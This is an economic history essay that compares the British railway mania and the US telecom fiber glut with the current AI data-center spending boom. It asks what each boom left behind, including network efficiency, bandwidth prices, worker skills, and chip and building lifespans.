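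Estimates of how much railroads benefited the United States economy have risen as economists have counted more kinds of benefit. Robert Fogel's study in the 1960s found that without the railroads, higher transport costs would have reduced national output by 2.7% in 1890. Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, argue that this misses a large gain in manufacturing. In their data, factories spent about $80 on materials, labor and capital for each $100 of revenue, which they take as a sign that most counties were producing too little. At that ratio, if a railroad brings a county's factories more customers and their sales rise by $1 million, their costs rise by $800,000. The economy gains the remaining $200,000 even if production methods don't improve.

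They estimated this effect by comparing counties whose access to markets improved by different amounts between 1860 and 1880. Much of the improvement came from track laid far away, which railroads were unlikely to have built because of a county's own prospects. They then modeled the whole economy in 1890 without railroads. With the same population, national productivity would have been 5.5% lower, on top of Fogel's 2.7%. If fewer people had come to the country, the loss would have been 27%, but much of that reflects a smaller economy rather than poorer workers.

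*Railroads and American Economic Growth* (Donaldson and Hornbeck, 2013) estimates that removing the railroads would have cut the value of American farmland by 64%. Extending the canal system would have made up only 13% of that loss, and improving country roads 20%.

Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that the capital in American railroads returned 48% a year to society, and that the railroads kept only 7% of that return, or about 3.4% a year. This fits the spillover argument well, but the estimate is an average over the whole system and compares all the railroads with none. It doesn't measure the return on the extra lines that only a mania would have built.

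### Did the extra lines help as much?

Local studies come somewhat closer to answering this question because they compare places that got a station with places that didn't. But companies preferred places that were already growing, which biases the comparison. In *Railways, divergence, and structural change in 19th century England and Wales* (2022), Bogart, You and colleagues dealt with this by mapping the cheapest routes between large towns. A village on such a route was more likely to get a station, whatever its own prospects.

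One study found that having a station by 1851 added 0.87 percentage points a year to a place's population growth over the next forty years and moved men out of farming. But places 3 to 15 km from a station grew more slowly than places farther away, so part of the local gain was a loss for nearby places. In Denmark, *Tracks to Modernity* (2025) also found that parishes with a railway grew and moved away from farming, and concluded that the railways had done more than move activity from one place to another.

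Patents are more direct evidence of whether railways sped up technology. Ravalli (2025), in *Essays on the Economy of 19th Century England*, studied districts that seem to have got a station only because they lay between more important places. A station raised patent applications per person by 77% between 1823 and 1861. Better access to customers explains over 40% of the effect, probably because a larger market makes it easier to recover the fixed cost of developing something new. Ravalli found no sign that the increase came from inventors moving in from neighboring districts, and estimates that better market access raised national productivity by 5%. But he found little effect on land values, which is odd if the stations were making these places much richer. He suggests that railways destroyed many local businesses while helping others.

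In the United States, Perlman's *Dense Enough To Be Brilliant* (2016) found that patents per person doubled in the twenty years after a railroad reached a county. According to Ravalli, a later version suggests that the increase was limited to low-quality patents. In England, leaving out the bottom three-quarters of patents by quality made little difference to the result.

These are good reasons to think that railways helped, but the lines of the 1840s mania were not typical. Campbell and Turner found that the districts that got their first station between 1843 and 1850 had far fewer people than the districts that already had one. Bogart and colleagues found that stations had almost no effect on population growth in the 60% of places that had been least populous in 1801. These results suggest that the average benefit of a station overstates what the mania added. The patent evidence suggests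 the opposite, because the largest gains came in districts that had been poorly connected before. Neither set of results covers second lines between the same two cities, where waste was most likely.

### Thirteen thousand miles instead of twenty

Quantitative evidence supports Quinn's complaint that the bubble left Britain with an inefficient network. The economist Mark Casson designed an alternative to the railway system of 1914. His evidence, described in *The evolution of the British railway network, 1825-1914* (Casson, 2005), included more than 2,000 sets of plans that promoters had deposited with the authorities, many for lines that nobody built. He compared possible networks by how much of the country they covered and how long journeys between sample places would take.

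Casson's hypothetical network would have provided about the same service with 13,000 miles of line instead of 20,000. It would have cost about 25% less to build, saving roughly 15% of a year's GDP. The real system had too many duplicate routes and dead-end branches, and too few lines across the country or around the large cities. People in the industry had made similar guesses long before. In 1853 Robert Stephenson, the leading railway engineer of the day, told a parliamentary committee that 14% to 18% of the money had been wasted, and he later raised his estimate to about 25%.

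Casson blames much of this on Parliament, which in 1845 gave up an attempt to have a government department review railway schemes together. Odlyzko (2016), in *The Early British Railway System, the Casson Counterfactual*, accepts the alternative network but doubts that any planner of the 1840s would have designed it. Casson's design serves the traffic of 1914 and relies on a method British planners did not have for predicting travel between towns.

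Planners would also have shared the mistaken ideas of their time. Most trips were short, but most people thought railways would earn their money by connecting distant cities. The promoters of the Manchester and Leeds Railway expected the average passenger to travel 31 miles, and the actual figure in 1843 was about 14. Because of this belief, people wanted direct lines, which ran as straight as possible and bypassed the towns in between. The prime minister, Robert Peel, strongly supported them. In 1852, when experts had come to see direct lines as costly mistakes, the engineer John Hawkshaw argued that government planning would have produced even more of them. Many of the country's best railway engineers were present, and there is no record that any of them disagreed.

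Odlyzko's reply is convincing about a master plan drawn up in 1845. It is a weaker defense of the mania, because cautious investors would not have needed a master plan. They would have built more slowly and could have learned from the first lines before paying for the rest. The evidence on short trips was available in 1843, but the case against direct lines was not widely accepted until the early 1850s, after companies had spent most of the mania's money.

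Government support was another alternative to a mania. Governments in most other countries helped finance their railways, and Britain guaranteed returns to investors in Indian lines. Lewis and Offer (2021), in *Railways as Patient Capital*, argue that private business alone cannot fund projects that take too long to pay back, and that revenue guarantees solve this problem by moving the risk to the government. Guarantees can also fund useless lines, but they don't require investors to misjudge demand by a factor of four.

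### How much sooner did the network arrive?

According to Bogart and colleagues, England and Wales gained 6,626 km of railway between 1845 and 1851, compared with 1,896 km in the previous six years. At the earlier pace, the same construction would have taken 21 years, until about 1866. On that assumption, the mania brought the network forward by about 15 years.

This probably overstates the mania's effect, because cautious investors would also have funded faster building. Receipts at the ten largest railways rose by 42% between 1842 and 1846, and most large companies raised their dividends substantially. If building had merely doubled from its earlier pace, the network would have reached its 1851 size around 1855 or 1856, four or five years later than it did. Doubling seems plausible because even in the 1850s, when investors distrusted railway shares, the British Isles added about 600 km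 a year, nearly twice the earlier pace in England and Wales.

A gain of between four and fifteen years is substantial, but it limits how much of the railways' benefit we can credit to the mania. The saving of 14% of national income in 1912 would have existed anyway if cautious investors had finished a similar network by the 1860s. The mania added only the benefits of the years in between, and Leunig found that the value of time saved was small at first. The country would eventually have paid for many of the same lines, so most of the £160 million was not pure waste. The cost of building early was whatever else that money could have done in the meantime, plus the money spent on lines that were never worth building.

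### Who held the losses

Railway spending peaked at a larger share of the economy in Britain in the 1840s than in the United States before the crash of 1873, yet the American crash seems to have done more damage. One likely reason is how the companies raised money. In 1850 bonds made up only 23% of British railway capital, and almost none defaulted. Shareholders, who had no right to demand their money back, bore most of the losses. Those losses ruined some families, but the fact that they fell mainly on shareholders fits Quinn's view that the damage stayed limited because banks were not heavily involved.

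The two British crashes of the 1860s are a closer comparison because they happened less than a year apart. The crash of 1866 brought down financial firms, and the government had to suspend the gold standard to stop the panic. Share prices fell by almost as much again in early 1867, when investors discovered how unsound many railways were. This time many investors shared the losses, the government refused to help, and the market dealt with the crisis by itself.

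American railroads had borrowed much more. Ahamed (2026) writes in *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression* that the network doubled from 35,000 to 70,000 miles between 1865 and 1872, and that bonds paid for more than three-quarters of the boom. Many of the new lines duplicated others or ran through thinly populated country, and by the fall of 1872 barely 100 of the 350 railroad companies were paying dividends.

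Jay Cooke, America's most prominent banker, had promised to raise $100 million for the Northern Pacific, a line from Lake Superior to the Pacific coast. By early 1873 he had raised $14 million. He began lending the railroad money from his own bank, whose depositors could withdraw at any time. On September 18, 1873, New York's largest banks refused to lend him any more and his bank closed. The stock exchange suspended trading for ten days, and within two years a third of American railroad bonds had stopped paying interest. In his book on the episode, Ahamed calls what followed the first Great Depression. The causes included both debt and the Franco-Prussian War, which had already made European investors less willing to buy American bonds.

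In Britain, companies had kept building through the crash because finishing a line was better than abandoning it. But a company can finish a line only if it can still raise the money. In the United States, the Northern Pacific ran out of funding with less than a third of its track in place, and work on new lines almost stopped across the country. Ahamed estimates that the American crash set the country's rail network back by about five years.

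## What did the telecom fiber glut leave behind?

Fiber looks like a better case for the subsidy argument than Britain's railways. Many American telecom companies went bankrupt after 2000 and the price of long-distance capacity collapsed, whereas hardly any railway companies went bankrupt in the 1840s. Capital spending by listed US telecom service companies rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then fell to $49 billion in 2002, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026).

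Most of the overbuilding was in the long-distance lines that connect cities, Gerena reported in *Beyond the Turmoil*. The rest of the network consists of shorter lines within each city and the "last mile" to individual homes and offices. Long-distance carriers owned only about 16% of the fiber miles that American phone companies had laid by 1998, according to figures in Galbi's *Growth in the "New Economy"* (2000). A fiber mile is one mile of a single strand, so a ten-mile cable with 100 strands contains 1,000 fiber miles.

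### A forecast a hundred times too high

Congress opened American phone markets to competition in 1996, just as the internet was becoming a business. Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003) argue in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* that the boom makes sense only given these changes in regulation and technology, which also made demand very hard to forecast. New carriers could raise money easily, and several built national networks for the same expected customers. Brookings' *The Uncertain Future of the Telecommunications Industry* argues that investment probably would not have exploded under the old regulated monopoly, and that if it had, regulators would probably have let the companies raise prices to recover the cost. Competition therefore encouraged overbuilding, but it also meant that investors paid for most of it instead of customers.

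Many people in the industry believed that internet traffic was doubling every three or four months. This had been roughly true in 1995 and 1996, when traffic grew about elevenfold each year, but in 1997 and 1998 traffic only doubled each year. Galbi traced the claim from its origin at UUNET, a large internet carrier, through another company's white paper to a 1998 Commerce Department report. A former head of the Federal Communications Commission later repeated a version of it in a book without giving a source. UUNET seems to have measured its network by multiplying bandwidth by distance. On that measure, extending a 100-mile line to 1,000 miles would count as tenfold growth, even if customers sent no more data.

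A second mistake was to apply the internet's growth rate to the whole network. At the end of 1997, the internet used only a tenth of long-distance bandwidth, according to Odlyzko's *What caused the telecom crash*. The table uses his figures and assumes that each growth rate lasted four years.

| | Share of bandwidth, end of 1997 | Growth per year | Size after four years (1997 total = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
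| Internet | 10% | 100% | 160 |
| Private data lines | 45% | 40% | 173 |
| Voice | 45% | 10% | 66 |
| Total | 100% | | 399 |

Calculated total demand grows about fourfold, which matches Odlyzko's estimate of actual growth by the end of 2001. If internet traffic had doubled every four months, as forecast, total demand would have grown about 410-fold. Capacity grew about 500-fold, so it would have roughly matched demand if the forecast had been correct.

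### Many colors in one strand

Carriers got 500 times the capacity partly by sending more data through each optical fiber, a thin strand of glass that carries data as pulses of laser light. In a simple system, one laser feeds each strand. Wavelength multiplexing sends the light of many lasers, each a slightly different color, down the same strand. Each color carries its own data, and a device at the other end separates the colors, much as a prism does. A carrier can upgrade a line without digging by replacing the equipment at the ends and at stations along the route. Galbi describes a system due to go on sale in 2000 that could send 560 billion bits per second through one strand for 3,600 km.

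Odlyzko estimates that long-distance fiber miles grew about fivefold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, while better equipment raised the capacity of each fiber about 100-fold. The equipment therefore caused most of the excess. With 1997 equipment, the new fiber would have raised the ratio of capacity to demand by only 25%. The new equipment would have raised that ratio 25-fold even if no fiber had been added.

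Multiplexing let existing cable carry much more traffic, whereas an AI chip can't be upgraded in this way. But multiplexing also reduced the need for new cable, which weakens the case that the boom was better than no boom. If each type of traffic had kept growing at the rates in the table, total demand would have reached 100 times its 1997 level in about 2007. In principle, cautious carriers could have met that decade of growth mostly by upgrading the fiber they already had.

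This probably understates what the new cable was worth. The latest equipment worked best on newer fiber, so old strands would not have gained the full hundredfold increase, and some places had little fiber to upgrade. Carriers' heavy spending on the equipment during the boom may also have sped up its development, but that benefit would not have depended on anyone getting leftover cable cheaply.

### Nineteen networks in shared trenches

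The Dallas Fed reported in early 2002 that American companies had spent $90 billion laying about 39 million miles of fiber between 1997 and 2001. It cited an estimate that carriers were using less than 3% of their long-distance capacity in April 2001. That figure doesn't account for peak traffic or differences between routes, so it overstates the spare capacity, but the glut was clearly very large.

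There were 19 national networks by 2001, but many carriers shared trenches, so the digging was less wasteful than that number suggests. Hogendorn (2004), in *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001*, used company filings, press releases and maps to work out who had built each route. Many carriers had bought the right to use fiber or empty conduit in someone else's trench, typically for 20 years, or had swapped such rights with rivals. Global Crossing owned none of the routes in its 20,000-mile national network.

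If one company digs a 10,000-mile route and sells two others the right to use it, their three maps show 30,000 miles of network, but only 10,000 miles of trench exist. When Hogendorn counted shared routes separately for each user, the national networks grew from about 96,000 miles in 1995 to 396,000 in 2001, a little over fourfold. When he counted each route once, they grew from 93,000 miles to 211,000, or about 2.3-fold. He concluded that the physical building was not excessive, and he blamed the sharing for making competition so ruinous.

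This is good evidence that there were fewer duplicate trenches than people assumed, but it doesn't show that the amount of fiber was reasonable, because route miles don't count the strands in each trench. Between 1997 and 2001, company-owned routes grew 1.8-fold, while Odlyzko estimates that fiber miles grew fivefold. By Hogendorn's measure of concentration, the owned routes were equivalent to eight national networks of equal size, all serving the major cities. The industry's revenue per mile of owned route was about a third lower in 2001 than in 1990. The boom probably left the country with about twice as many long-distance route miles, but many of the new routes connected cities that already had several.

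Sharing trenches also made it easier for failed companies to leave the market. A bankrupt nineteenth-century railroad usually came back with less debt and the same track, so its rivals faced as much competition as before. A carrier that only held rights in other companies' trenches could give up those rights. One such carrier, EPIK, cut its network from 11,500 miles to 1,244 in a year and became a regional company in Florida again.

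### Prices fell before the bankruptcies

A high-speed link between Los Angeles and New York cost $1.8 million a year in 2000, $590,000 in 2001 and $194,000 in 2002. The price fell by about two-thirds each year, or 89% in total. Galbi found that average bandwidth prices barely fell in the second half of the 1990s, so customers seem to have got most of the benefit only after the boom ended.

Bandwidth prices fell because many sellers were competing with capacity they had already paid for. New entrants had newer equipment with lower costs and undercut older networks, which often matched every cut. In *Bandwidth price collapse* (Beckert, 2002), an analyst at the research firm TeleGeography reported that many carriers were selling capacity for 99% less than when they had built their networks two or three years earlier. Several European cities had as many as 20 wholesale suppliers.

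Global Crossing and Williams, two of the largest new carriers, filed for bankruptcy in 2002, after the Los Angeles–New York price had already fallen by two-thirds. Low prices caused the bankruptcies more than the other way around, although bankruptcy could then help keep prices low. Beckert thought carriers might come out of bankruptcy with networks at a tenth of the cost of building them. One network's chief executive complained that companies would almost have to go bankrupt to compete.

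Some of the new owners were the failed carriers' lenders. They often had little use for the cable, and could agree to cut a carrier's debts and let it keep operating. They sometimes got assets nobody wanted, which carriers had acquired through swaps to inflate their reported revenue. In September 2001, for example, Enron and Qwest completed a swap worth more than $500 million, mainly involving dark fiber between Salt Lake City and New Orleans, a route on which both already had plenty of capacity. Robert Atkinson of Columbia University told Gerena that companies could buy bankrupt firms' assets for "one cent on the dollar", probably a loose way of saying they were very cheap.

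But Beckert doubted that prices could fall much further, because even the most competitive carriers were already selling at or below cost. Some companies close to bankruptcy were charging more than their stable rivals. This suggests that most of the fall in prices did not depend on a change of ownership.

The most relevant price for internet companies is the price of transit, the service they buy from a carrier to exchange traffic with the rest of the internet. DrPeering's *A Business Case for Peering in 2010* lists American transit prices per megabit per second of $1,200 in 1998, $675 in 2000, $200 in 2002, $75 in 2005 and $5 in 2010. Prices fell by about 25% a year from 1998 to 2000, before the crash, then by 46% a year to 2002, 28% a year to 2005 and 42% a year to 2010.

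Prices fell fastest in the crash years, as the subsidy argument predicts. But they fell almost as fast in the second half of the decade, when leftover fiber had already been cheap for years. A glut can explain a large drop in price, but for prices to keep falling for a decade, equipment must also keep improving or competition must keep increasing.

### Did free fiber make YouTube possible?

In one popular account, the fiber that bankrupt carriers left behind made online video and cloud computing possible. TechFinitive's *The infrastructure nobody wanted is the infrastructure everyone uses*, for example, says the discarded capacity later carried traffic for Netflix, Zoom and corporate clouds. It also says the carrier Level 3 built its network largely by absorbing capacity from failed competitors.

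Bandwidth was still a large expense for YouTube, which launched in 2005. Its bandwidth bill was approaching $1 million a month in spring 2006, according to a Forbes article quoted in Writers Write's *Burn Rate and YouTube's Mega Bandwidth Bill* (2006). Much of this went to Limelight Networks, a company that delivers videos and other files for websites. YouTube had raised $11.5 million from investors in the previous year.

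But transit had become much cheaper, falling from $675 in 2000 to $50 in 2006. If YouTube's bill had been higher in the same proportion, it would have been about $13.5 million a month, more than the company had raised in a year. Transit was also most of the cost of distributing video. In a cost model from RIPE's *The Next Wave*, a presentation for network operators, sending out 8.6 million videos a month costs $1.73 million, or 20 cents per video. Transit at $10 makes up more than 90% of that. At the 2000 transit price, each video would have cost more than $12.

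The glut may have brought cheap online video forward by about three years. If transit prices had kept falling by 25% a year after 2000, they would have been about $120 in 2006 and would have reached $50 around 2009. At $120, YouTube's bill in 2006 would have been about $2.4 million a month, which might have been too much for a new company with hardly any revenue. The three-year estimate is very rough, because the boom also affected prices from 1998 to 2000, and without it they might have fallen more slowly. On the other hand, multiplexing could have made them fall faster after 2000 even if carriers had laid much less cable.

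YouTube also needed several things that had nothing to do with long-distance fiber. In Sequoia Capital's *YouTube ft. Steve Chen*, the company's founders and first major investor recall that digital cameras had begun recording video and many American homes were just getting broadband. People often had to download special software to watch a clip, a problem YouTube solved after co-founder Jawed Karim noticed an advertisement that played video using Flash, a common browser add-on. YouTube began as a dating site, and nobody uploaded a video in its first week. Cheap bandwidth let the company survive its later growth, but it didn't give people a reason to use the site.

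Google is the best-documented case of a company that bought the leftover cable itself. WNYC Studios' *A Superhighway of One's Own* reports that the journalist Om Malik found Google had spent a year buying dark fiber, which is optical cable in the ground that has not been connected to transmission equipment, around the country for "pennies on the dollar". In Data Center Knowledge's *Google* (2006), a Google manager confirmed that the company had made large purchases and said it needed the fiber to connect its data centers to each other and to AT&T's network.

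Google probably saved a lot of money this way, but it could have afforded to pay more. eWeek reported that Google expected to spend over $800 million on capital projects in 2005, and some analysts thought part of this was going to dark fiber. Google would therefore probably have connected its data centers even without the glut. YouTube is a stronger example for the subsidy argument because it had so little money, although it benefited through lower prices and didn't need to own any cable. *Google-YouTube* (Miller, 2006) reports that Limelight was still delivering YouTube's videos when Google bought the company in October 2006.

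Nobody can say how much Netflix and cloud traffic ran through boom-era cable. More than a decade after the crash, much of that cable was still dark, or unused, and nobody had a clear idea how much, according to Communications of the ACM's *Dark Fiber Is Lighting Up*. Users came gradually, with the share of American academic institutions that had a dark fiber link to their internet provider rising from 29% in 2005 to 47% in 2011. Wireless companies also began to buy dark fiber to connect their cell towers.

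Companies were also laying new cable by then, installing about 19 million miles of fiber in the United States in 2011, the most since 2000. A Level 3 executive explained that the new lines went to new places and buildings, because fiber still reached only a small share of the country's buildings. Location still limits how much existing fiber the largest users can use. IEEE ComSoc's *Verizon's $1 Billion Google Dark Fiber Deal Highlights Importance of Optical Networks* reports that Verizon will use existing fiber for Google where possible but build new routes where necessary.

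### Why cheap long-distance fiber was not enough

Even free dark fiber is expensive to use. Qwest stated in a 2001 regulatory filing that lighting a fiber, which means adding the lasers and other equipment needed for service, cost one to two times as much as laying it. Shread (2001), in *Telecom Shakeout, Part II*, notes that Qwest used this to argue that there was no glut, since nobody would light the fiber unless it was profitable. Qwest had an interest in denying a glut, but the cost was real. If a cable costs $100 million to lay and another $100 million to $200 million to light, getting the cable for free saves a third to a half of the total. The equipment also becomes outdated, so the owner pays part of the lighting cost again with each upgrade.

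A larger limit was the last mile, where most of the cost was labor and overhead. According to Odlyzko's *Roxane Googin's predictions and the telecom world* (2002), this cost had stayed high for years while electronics and optics became cheaper. Long-distance transport was already cheap. Even before the crash, carriers could buy voice calls wholesale for less than a penny a minute.

Local competition was also weak. Established local phone companies still had an effective monopoly on the wires into most homes, and rivals often struggled to get access to them. While the wholesale price of the Los Angeles–New York link was collapsing, the prices consumers paid for telecom services had risen by 14% since 1998, according to the Dallas Fed. In July 2002, Brookings called the pace of broadband deployment "seriously inadequate". A consultant told Gerena that 96% of rural areas had no affordable high-speed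 service, and that where high-speed access was available, it might cost 10 to 20 times as much as in a city.

Cheap long-distance capacity helped some local phone companies. US LEC, a carrier in Charlotte, leased it to reach new cities and moved customers onto its own lines once there was enough demand. Odlyzko also thought new local carriers would survive more easily because they could buy long-distance transport for very little. The glut helped these carriers indirectly, but they still had to pay for the local part of the network.

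Home broadband spread mostly independently of the telecom boom and crash. The number of American households with it roughly tripled in 2001, in the middle of the crash, which was fast by historical standards. The United States had 0.7 million cell phones in 1986, 7.6 million in 1991 and 115 million only in 2001, even though people found them very useful. Odlyzko argued that a new technology usually takes about a decade to spread widely because people need time to find out what it is good for.

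South Korea shows that price mattered too. More than half of its households had broadband by the end of 2001, when prices there were much lower than the $40 to $50 a month that Americans paid. If broadband had been as cheap in the United States, more households would probably have subscribed early, and online video would have had an audience sooner. But the investment boom made long-distance fiber cheap, and that part of the network was already close to cheap and accounted for only a small part of the monthly price.

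### Jobs, research and careers

Telecom services survived the crash. Odlyzko estimates that the sector's total revenue kept growing by 5% to 10% a year, so customers could use the network much as before. The crash was worst for companies that depended on continued investment, especially equipment makers. Starr (2002) reported in *The Great Telecom Implosion* that, by September 2002, half a million people had lost their jobs and telecom shares had lost about $2 trillion in value. Much of that value had only ever existed on paper.

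Nortel announced 49,000 layoffs in 2001, or 52% of its workforce at the start of the year. Lucent, which owned the research organization Bell Labs, announced about 45,000, or 40%. Corning, which made optical fiber, announced cuts of 30%. Nortel and Lucent were among the leading makers of the optical equipment that had greatly increased capacity, so the crash badly hurt the companies responsible for the boom's most valuable progress.

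Layoffs are only a crude guide to how much research was lost, because companies also cut factory, sales and office jobs. But companies that shrink this much, after their customers have cut spending by more than half, are unlikely to keep paying for research at the old rate. Some researchers will have found useful work elsewhere. Transit prices kept falling after the crash, but we can't tell from them how much faster progress would have been if the laboratories had kept their budgets. These losses are relative to a continued boom, and some of the jobs and research would never have existed without the boom.

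The boom also drew young people into technology. *Technology Boom, Labor Reallocation, and Human Capital Depreciation* (Hombert and Matray, 2019) uses French payroll records to follow skilled workers (mainly managers and professionals) from their first jobs until 2015. The share of new skilled workers who started in information and communication technology rose from 17% to 31% during the boom, then fell back to 19%. Those who started there between 1998 and 2001 at first earned 5% more than similar people who started in other industries in the same years, but by 2015 they earned 6% less. Over their first fifteen years, they earned about €18,000, or 4%, less in total.

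The workers' wage losses seem to come from having learned skills during the boom that soon became outdated. Among those who started in the industry during the boom, only people in scientific and technical jobs had unusually low wage growth. Almost all of the shortfall came from smaller raises while people stayed in the same job, which is hard to explain by layoffs. The boom attracting less able people doesn't seem to explain the losses either, because workers who joined between 1994 and 1996, before the boom could have tempted them, were also 6% behind by 2015. If the cause were low demand for technology workers after the crash, people who joined between 2003 and 2005 should have done badly too, but they started slightly behind workers in other industries and then caught up.

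Hombert and Matray (2026), in *Innovation Booms, Easy Financing, and Human Capital Accumulation*, add that investors' money went disproportionately to the companies whose workers' productivity later fell the most. The loss therefore came more from the boom than from the crash. If the boom had continued, it might have drawn even more people into skills that would not last. In Sweden, the crash seems to have mattered more in the short run. Liu (2024), in *How IT Specialized Majors Pay Off*, found that new graduates with specialized IT degrees earned a large premium during the boom, but only two years later, after the crash, new IT graduates earned less than graduates in other fields.

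These studies measure what workers earned, which may be much less than their work was worth to everyone else. An engineer whose skills were outdated by 2005 might still have helped develop equipment that made data cheaper for decades. But the French results are evidence against the idea that a boom reliably leaves behind a more skilled workforce, because much of what people learned in the boom lost its value faster than the cable did.

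## What would an AI crash leave behind, and how long would it last?

Old fiber stayed useful partly because carriers could raise its capacity by changing the equipment at each end. Most of the spending in the AI boom is on equipment, which companies expect to replace within about six years. What a crash would leave behind therefore depends on how much is spent on things that last longer, and on how fast chips improve afterwards.

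### How large the boom is

The research firm TrendForce expects nine large cloud companies to spend $957 billion in 2026 on capital expenditure (capex), or spending on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power supply. That is 106% more than in 2025, and TrendForce expects more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers' 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). Five of the companies are American (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) and four are Chinese. In May, TrendForce's *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026) put the 2026 total at $830 billion.

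Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft alone plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). This is a little over 2% of American GDP, although some of the money goes abroad. British railway construction reached an estimated 6.7% of GDP in 1847. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left over after capital spending, has fallen 70% in a year to $62 billion.

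These totals include some spending that has little to do with AI. Only $51.1 billion of Amazon's $78.7 billion in third-quarter capex went to its cloud business. Rising prices also make the boom look larger in dollars than it is in physical capacity. IDC's *Servers Market Insights* (2026) forecasts that server makers' revenue will grow by 54% in 2026 while the number of servers they ship grows by only about 12%, so the average server costs about 38% more. Some of the increase pays for more powerful machines and some for more expensive components. TrendForce attributed about $25 billion of the $190 billion Microsoft was then planning to spend to rising component costs.

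Memory accounts for much of the increase. Evertiq's *Memory to account for 68% of cloud giant CapEx by 2027* (2026) reports that contract prices for server memory rose by 64% in the second half of 2025, and that TrendForce projected a further rise of about 270% in 2026. Together, these increases would make memory about six times as expensive as in mid-2025. A company that pays $600 for memory that used to cost $100 leaves no more memory behind after a crash. The extra $500 goes to the memory makers, who may spend some of it on new factories.

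One physical measure of the boom is how much power the world's data centers can use. TrendForce expects this capacity to reach about 155 gigawatts in 2026, up 29% in one year, according to a report on ohsem.me (2026). The increase of about 35 gigawatts is roughly the output of 35 large nuclear reactors.

### What the money buys

Google's parent company, Alphabet, gives the clearest breakdown. In a statement that Fitzgerald quotes, it said that 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment, and 35% to data centers. It doesn't separate chips from networking, or buildings from power equipment. TrendForce expects worldwide sales of AI servers to reach about $479 billion in 2026. If the nine companies bought all of those servers, the purchases would account for half of their capex. Together, these figures give a rough split of the spending.

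| | Share of spending | Useful life in Alphabet's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| AI servers, including chips and memory | Up to about 50% | 6 years |
| Other servers and networking equipment | About 15% or more | 6 years |
| Buildings, with their power and cooling equipment | About 35% | 7 to 40 years |

The split assumes that the other companies spend like Alphabet, which may not be true. It is also hard to reconcile with TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026), which estimates that memory will account for 47% of the large cloud companies' capex in 2026 and 68% in 2027. The 2027 figure is larger than the share Alphabet now spends on all its servers and networking equipment. Either hardware will take a much larger share in 2027, leaving even less for buildings, or the forecast is too high.

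A useful life is the number of years over which a company spreads an asset's cost in its accounts. Suppose a company spends $100 billion in the same proportions as Alphabet, with $65 billion going to hardware and $35 billion to buildings and power equipment, and expects the buildings and power equipment to last 20 years on average. After five years, the hardware would be worth about $11 billion in its accounts, and the buildings and power equipment about $26 billion. Buildings and power equipment would then make up about 70% of the remaining value, compared with 35% of the original spending.

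If the nine companies divide their spending as Alphabet does, that third would come to about $335 billion for buildings and power equipment in 2026 alone. American companies spent $90 billion laying fiber between 1997 and 2001, about $170 billion in today's money. So even if every AI chip became worthless after a crash, the AI boom would leave behind more long-lived construction than the fiber boom did, at least measured by cost.

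### Is capacity idle or short?

At the end of 2026, AI computing capacity is scarce. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts in October that "we still have demand that exceeds supply", as Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*. Revenue at Microsoft's Azure cloud business had grown by 48% in a year, and Google's cloud revenue had more than doubled. Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending forecast from $175 billion to $170 billion, but only because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

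Rental prices also suggest a shortage. Nvidia's B200, one of its newer AI chips, rented for about $9.52 an hour in late November, 4.7% more than a week earlier, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The price of the more expensive B300 fell to $10.85 an hour, but prices for two older chips, the H100 and H200, rose. By contrast, American carriers were using less than 3% of their long-distance fiber capacity in April 2001.

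A glut of AI capacity could still follow the current shortage. Bandwidth prices barely fell while the telecom boom lasted, then dropped by about two-thirds a year once it ended. Companies also order AI capacity years before they can use it. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, plus $152 billion of leases and other obligations.

Suppose demand and capacity are both 100 units today, and companies have ordered enough to raise capacity to 250 units in two years. If demand grows by 60% a year, it reaches 256 and all the capacity is in use. If demand grows by only 20% a year, it reaches 144, and 42% of the capacity sits idle even though demand never fell.

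Some of today's demand also depends on the boom, because AI companies rent chips partly with investors' money. OpenAI had reported revenue of $13 billion and deals worth $1.4 trillion when Stratechery discussed it in late 2025. If investors stopped funding such deals, demand could fall just as the capacity arrived.

### How long does a chip stay useful?

Alphabet's figure of six years is near the top of the range of estimates. Kshirsagar, in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, gives AI chips a useful life of one to three years, because better chips replace them quickly and heavy use wears them out. In Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?*, Shane Greenstein of Harvard Business School says companies are building AI data centers expected to last perhaps three to five years.

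The choice greatly affects whether the boom can pay for itself. The investor Harris Kupperman first estimated that AI companies would need $160 billion of revenue a year for at least a decade to break even on their 2025 capex. Within a few months he doubled this to at least $320 billion, because he had come to think the data centers would become obsolete much faster.

A company can also lengthen the accounting life of its buildings without making them last longer. Microsoft did this with its data centers in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* (2026). Spreading $10 billion of buildings over 20 years instead of 15 lowers the yearly expense from $667 million to $500 million, which raises reported profit.

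Rental prices are better evidence than accounting lives because they show what customers will pay. The chip rental company Massed Compute publishes a price list, which Mills (2026) gives in *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri*. On October 8, 2026, it included these three Nvidia chips:

| Chip | Year Nvidia introduced it | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | $1.35 to $1.38 |
| H100 | 2022 | $2.73 |
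| H200 | 2023 | $3.62 |

These are one company's prices, but a wider measure gives nearly the same figure for the H100. Customers of neoclouds, newer companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, were paying an average of $2.74 an hour to rent one in mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price was higher, at $3.53.

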